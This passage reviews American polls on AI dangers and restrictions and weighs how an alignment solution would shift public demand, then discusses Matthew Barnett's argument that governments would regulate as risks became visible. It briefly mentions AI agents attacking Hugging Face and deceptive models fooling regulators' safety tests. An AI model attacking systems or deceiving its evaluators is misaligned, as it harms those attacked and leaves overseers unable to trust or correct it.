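An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October covered the widest list of dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports how many respondents saw a "high risk" of each one from the growth of AI. The last column is a rough judgment of how much a full alignment solution would help.

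| Danger | Share who saw a high risk | Effect of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Partial, since people could still order attacks |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% | None, or worse |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% | None, or worse |
| More economic inequality | 54% | Little |
| Human extinction | 33% | Large |

Extinction is the danger alignment would reduce most, but it came last in the poll. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may still care more about it than about inequality, and the poll did not ask people to weigh the two against each other.

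Chapman University's annual survey of American fears had similar results. AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The university ran the survey in the spring, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so fear of disobedient AI may have grown since.

An alignment solution would satisfy much of the public demand for human control of AI but would leave the demand for job protection as strong as before. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

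### Support for waiting "until proven safe"

Survey questions that attach a condition to a restriction give a better indication of what people would want after a solution. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels on 10–11 June 2026. In its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it, and 8% disagreed. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys, so true support may be lower.

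In the same survey, support for a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe depended heavily on the alternative. When voters had to choose between the ban and no regulation, they favored the ban by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, they favored the standards by 66% to 21%. Many of the people who chose the ban over no regulation evidently wanted some protection and would have preferred a milder kind.

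In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, 40% of American adults wanted to halt development of "expert-level" AI until someone proved it controllable and safe, while 17% thought nobody should ever develop it. So about seven in ten of these opponents might accept such AI after an alignment solution. Outright opposition to superhuman AI is more common. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of the public thought nobody should ever develop it.

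Some polls measure support for several restrictions together, even though an alignment solution would affect them differently. Common Dreams reported in September that more than two thirds of voters supported the proposal by Sanders and Casar to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence completely. A solution might persuade some of these voters that the pause could end, but the proposal would still ban superintelligence.

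None of these answers shows what people would accept once a solution existed. People interpret "proven safe" differently, and someone who imagines a unanimous panel of scientists may not be satisfied with a company's safety case. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a company that announced its own solution would start at a disadvantage.

People also answer differently when they have to give something up. Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people in early 2026 for Fathom, an AI policy group, and tested its proposals against drawbacks such as legal risks for companies and higher costs for taxpayers. Axios reported the result as *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). After an alignment solution, people would more easily see what they give up by waiting. If an aligned system could design a cancer drug,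 some who now tell pollsters they want to wait might change their minds.

Many people also hold these opinions without acting on them. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Politicians could probably ignore most of that concern as long as voters cared more about other issues.

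Experience with AI might reduce opposition further. The Chapman survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, but this could be because worried people avoid it. A reliable aligned system would attract more users, but a rise in unemployment might make those users angrier. Polls taken before either event can't show which effect would be larger.

### Would society respond anyway?

If people already see these dangers, they may deal with them without special restrictions adopted in advance. The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett made a version of this argument in 2023. He thought stories about AI disasters too often assumed people would ignore the danger until it was too late. Governments had already held a safety summit and begun writing rules while AI was still relatively harmless, so he expected stricter regulation as AI became more powerful and familiar.

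Barnett favored regulation that starts modestly and changes with the evidence, and saw no strong case for an immediate, indefinite worldwide pause. He estimated a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He worried more about hasty, badly designed laws. His example was the 1998 American copyright law, which banned breaking digital locks even when doing so infringed no copyright, and may have discouraged some security research.

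Critics replied that attention does not guarantee good policy. One thought a government might pass mostly sensible rules but leave a huge gap for openly published models, and that this gap would matter most for misuse. Others said people worried about AI risk had caused much of the recent progress, so it was wrong to assume governments would have acted without them. Habryka, of LessWrong, did not expect regulators to adopt tests that a deceptive model could not fool.

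Events since then support parts of both views. Barnett was right that the public would notice, but the federal accord is voluntary and the state laws mainly require disclosure. The Pulse of NH reports that two-thirds of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

Barnett's argument works best for dangers that people can see in time to correct. If AI starts replacing accountants, unemployment figures will show it, and a legislature can pay for retraining or tax the companies. Waiting for visible harm is much riskier with a pathogen that can spread before anyone identifies it, or with a coup whose leaders can cancel the next election. Gradual disempowerment would be slow enough to notice, but by the time most people wanted to reverse it, governments might no longer have much reason to listen to them.
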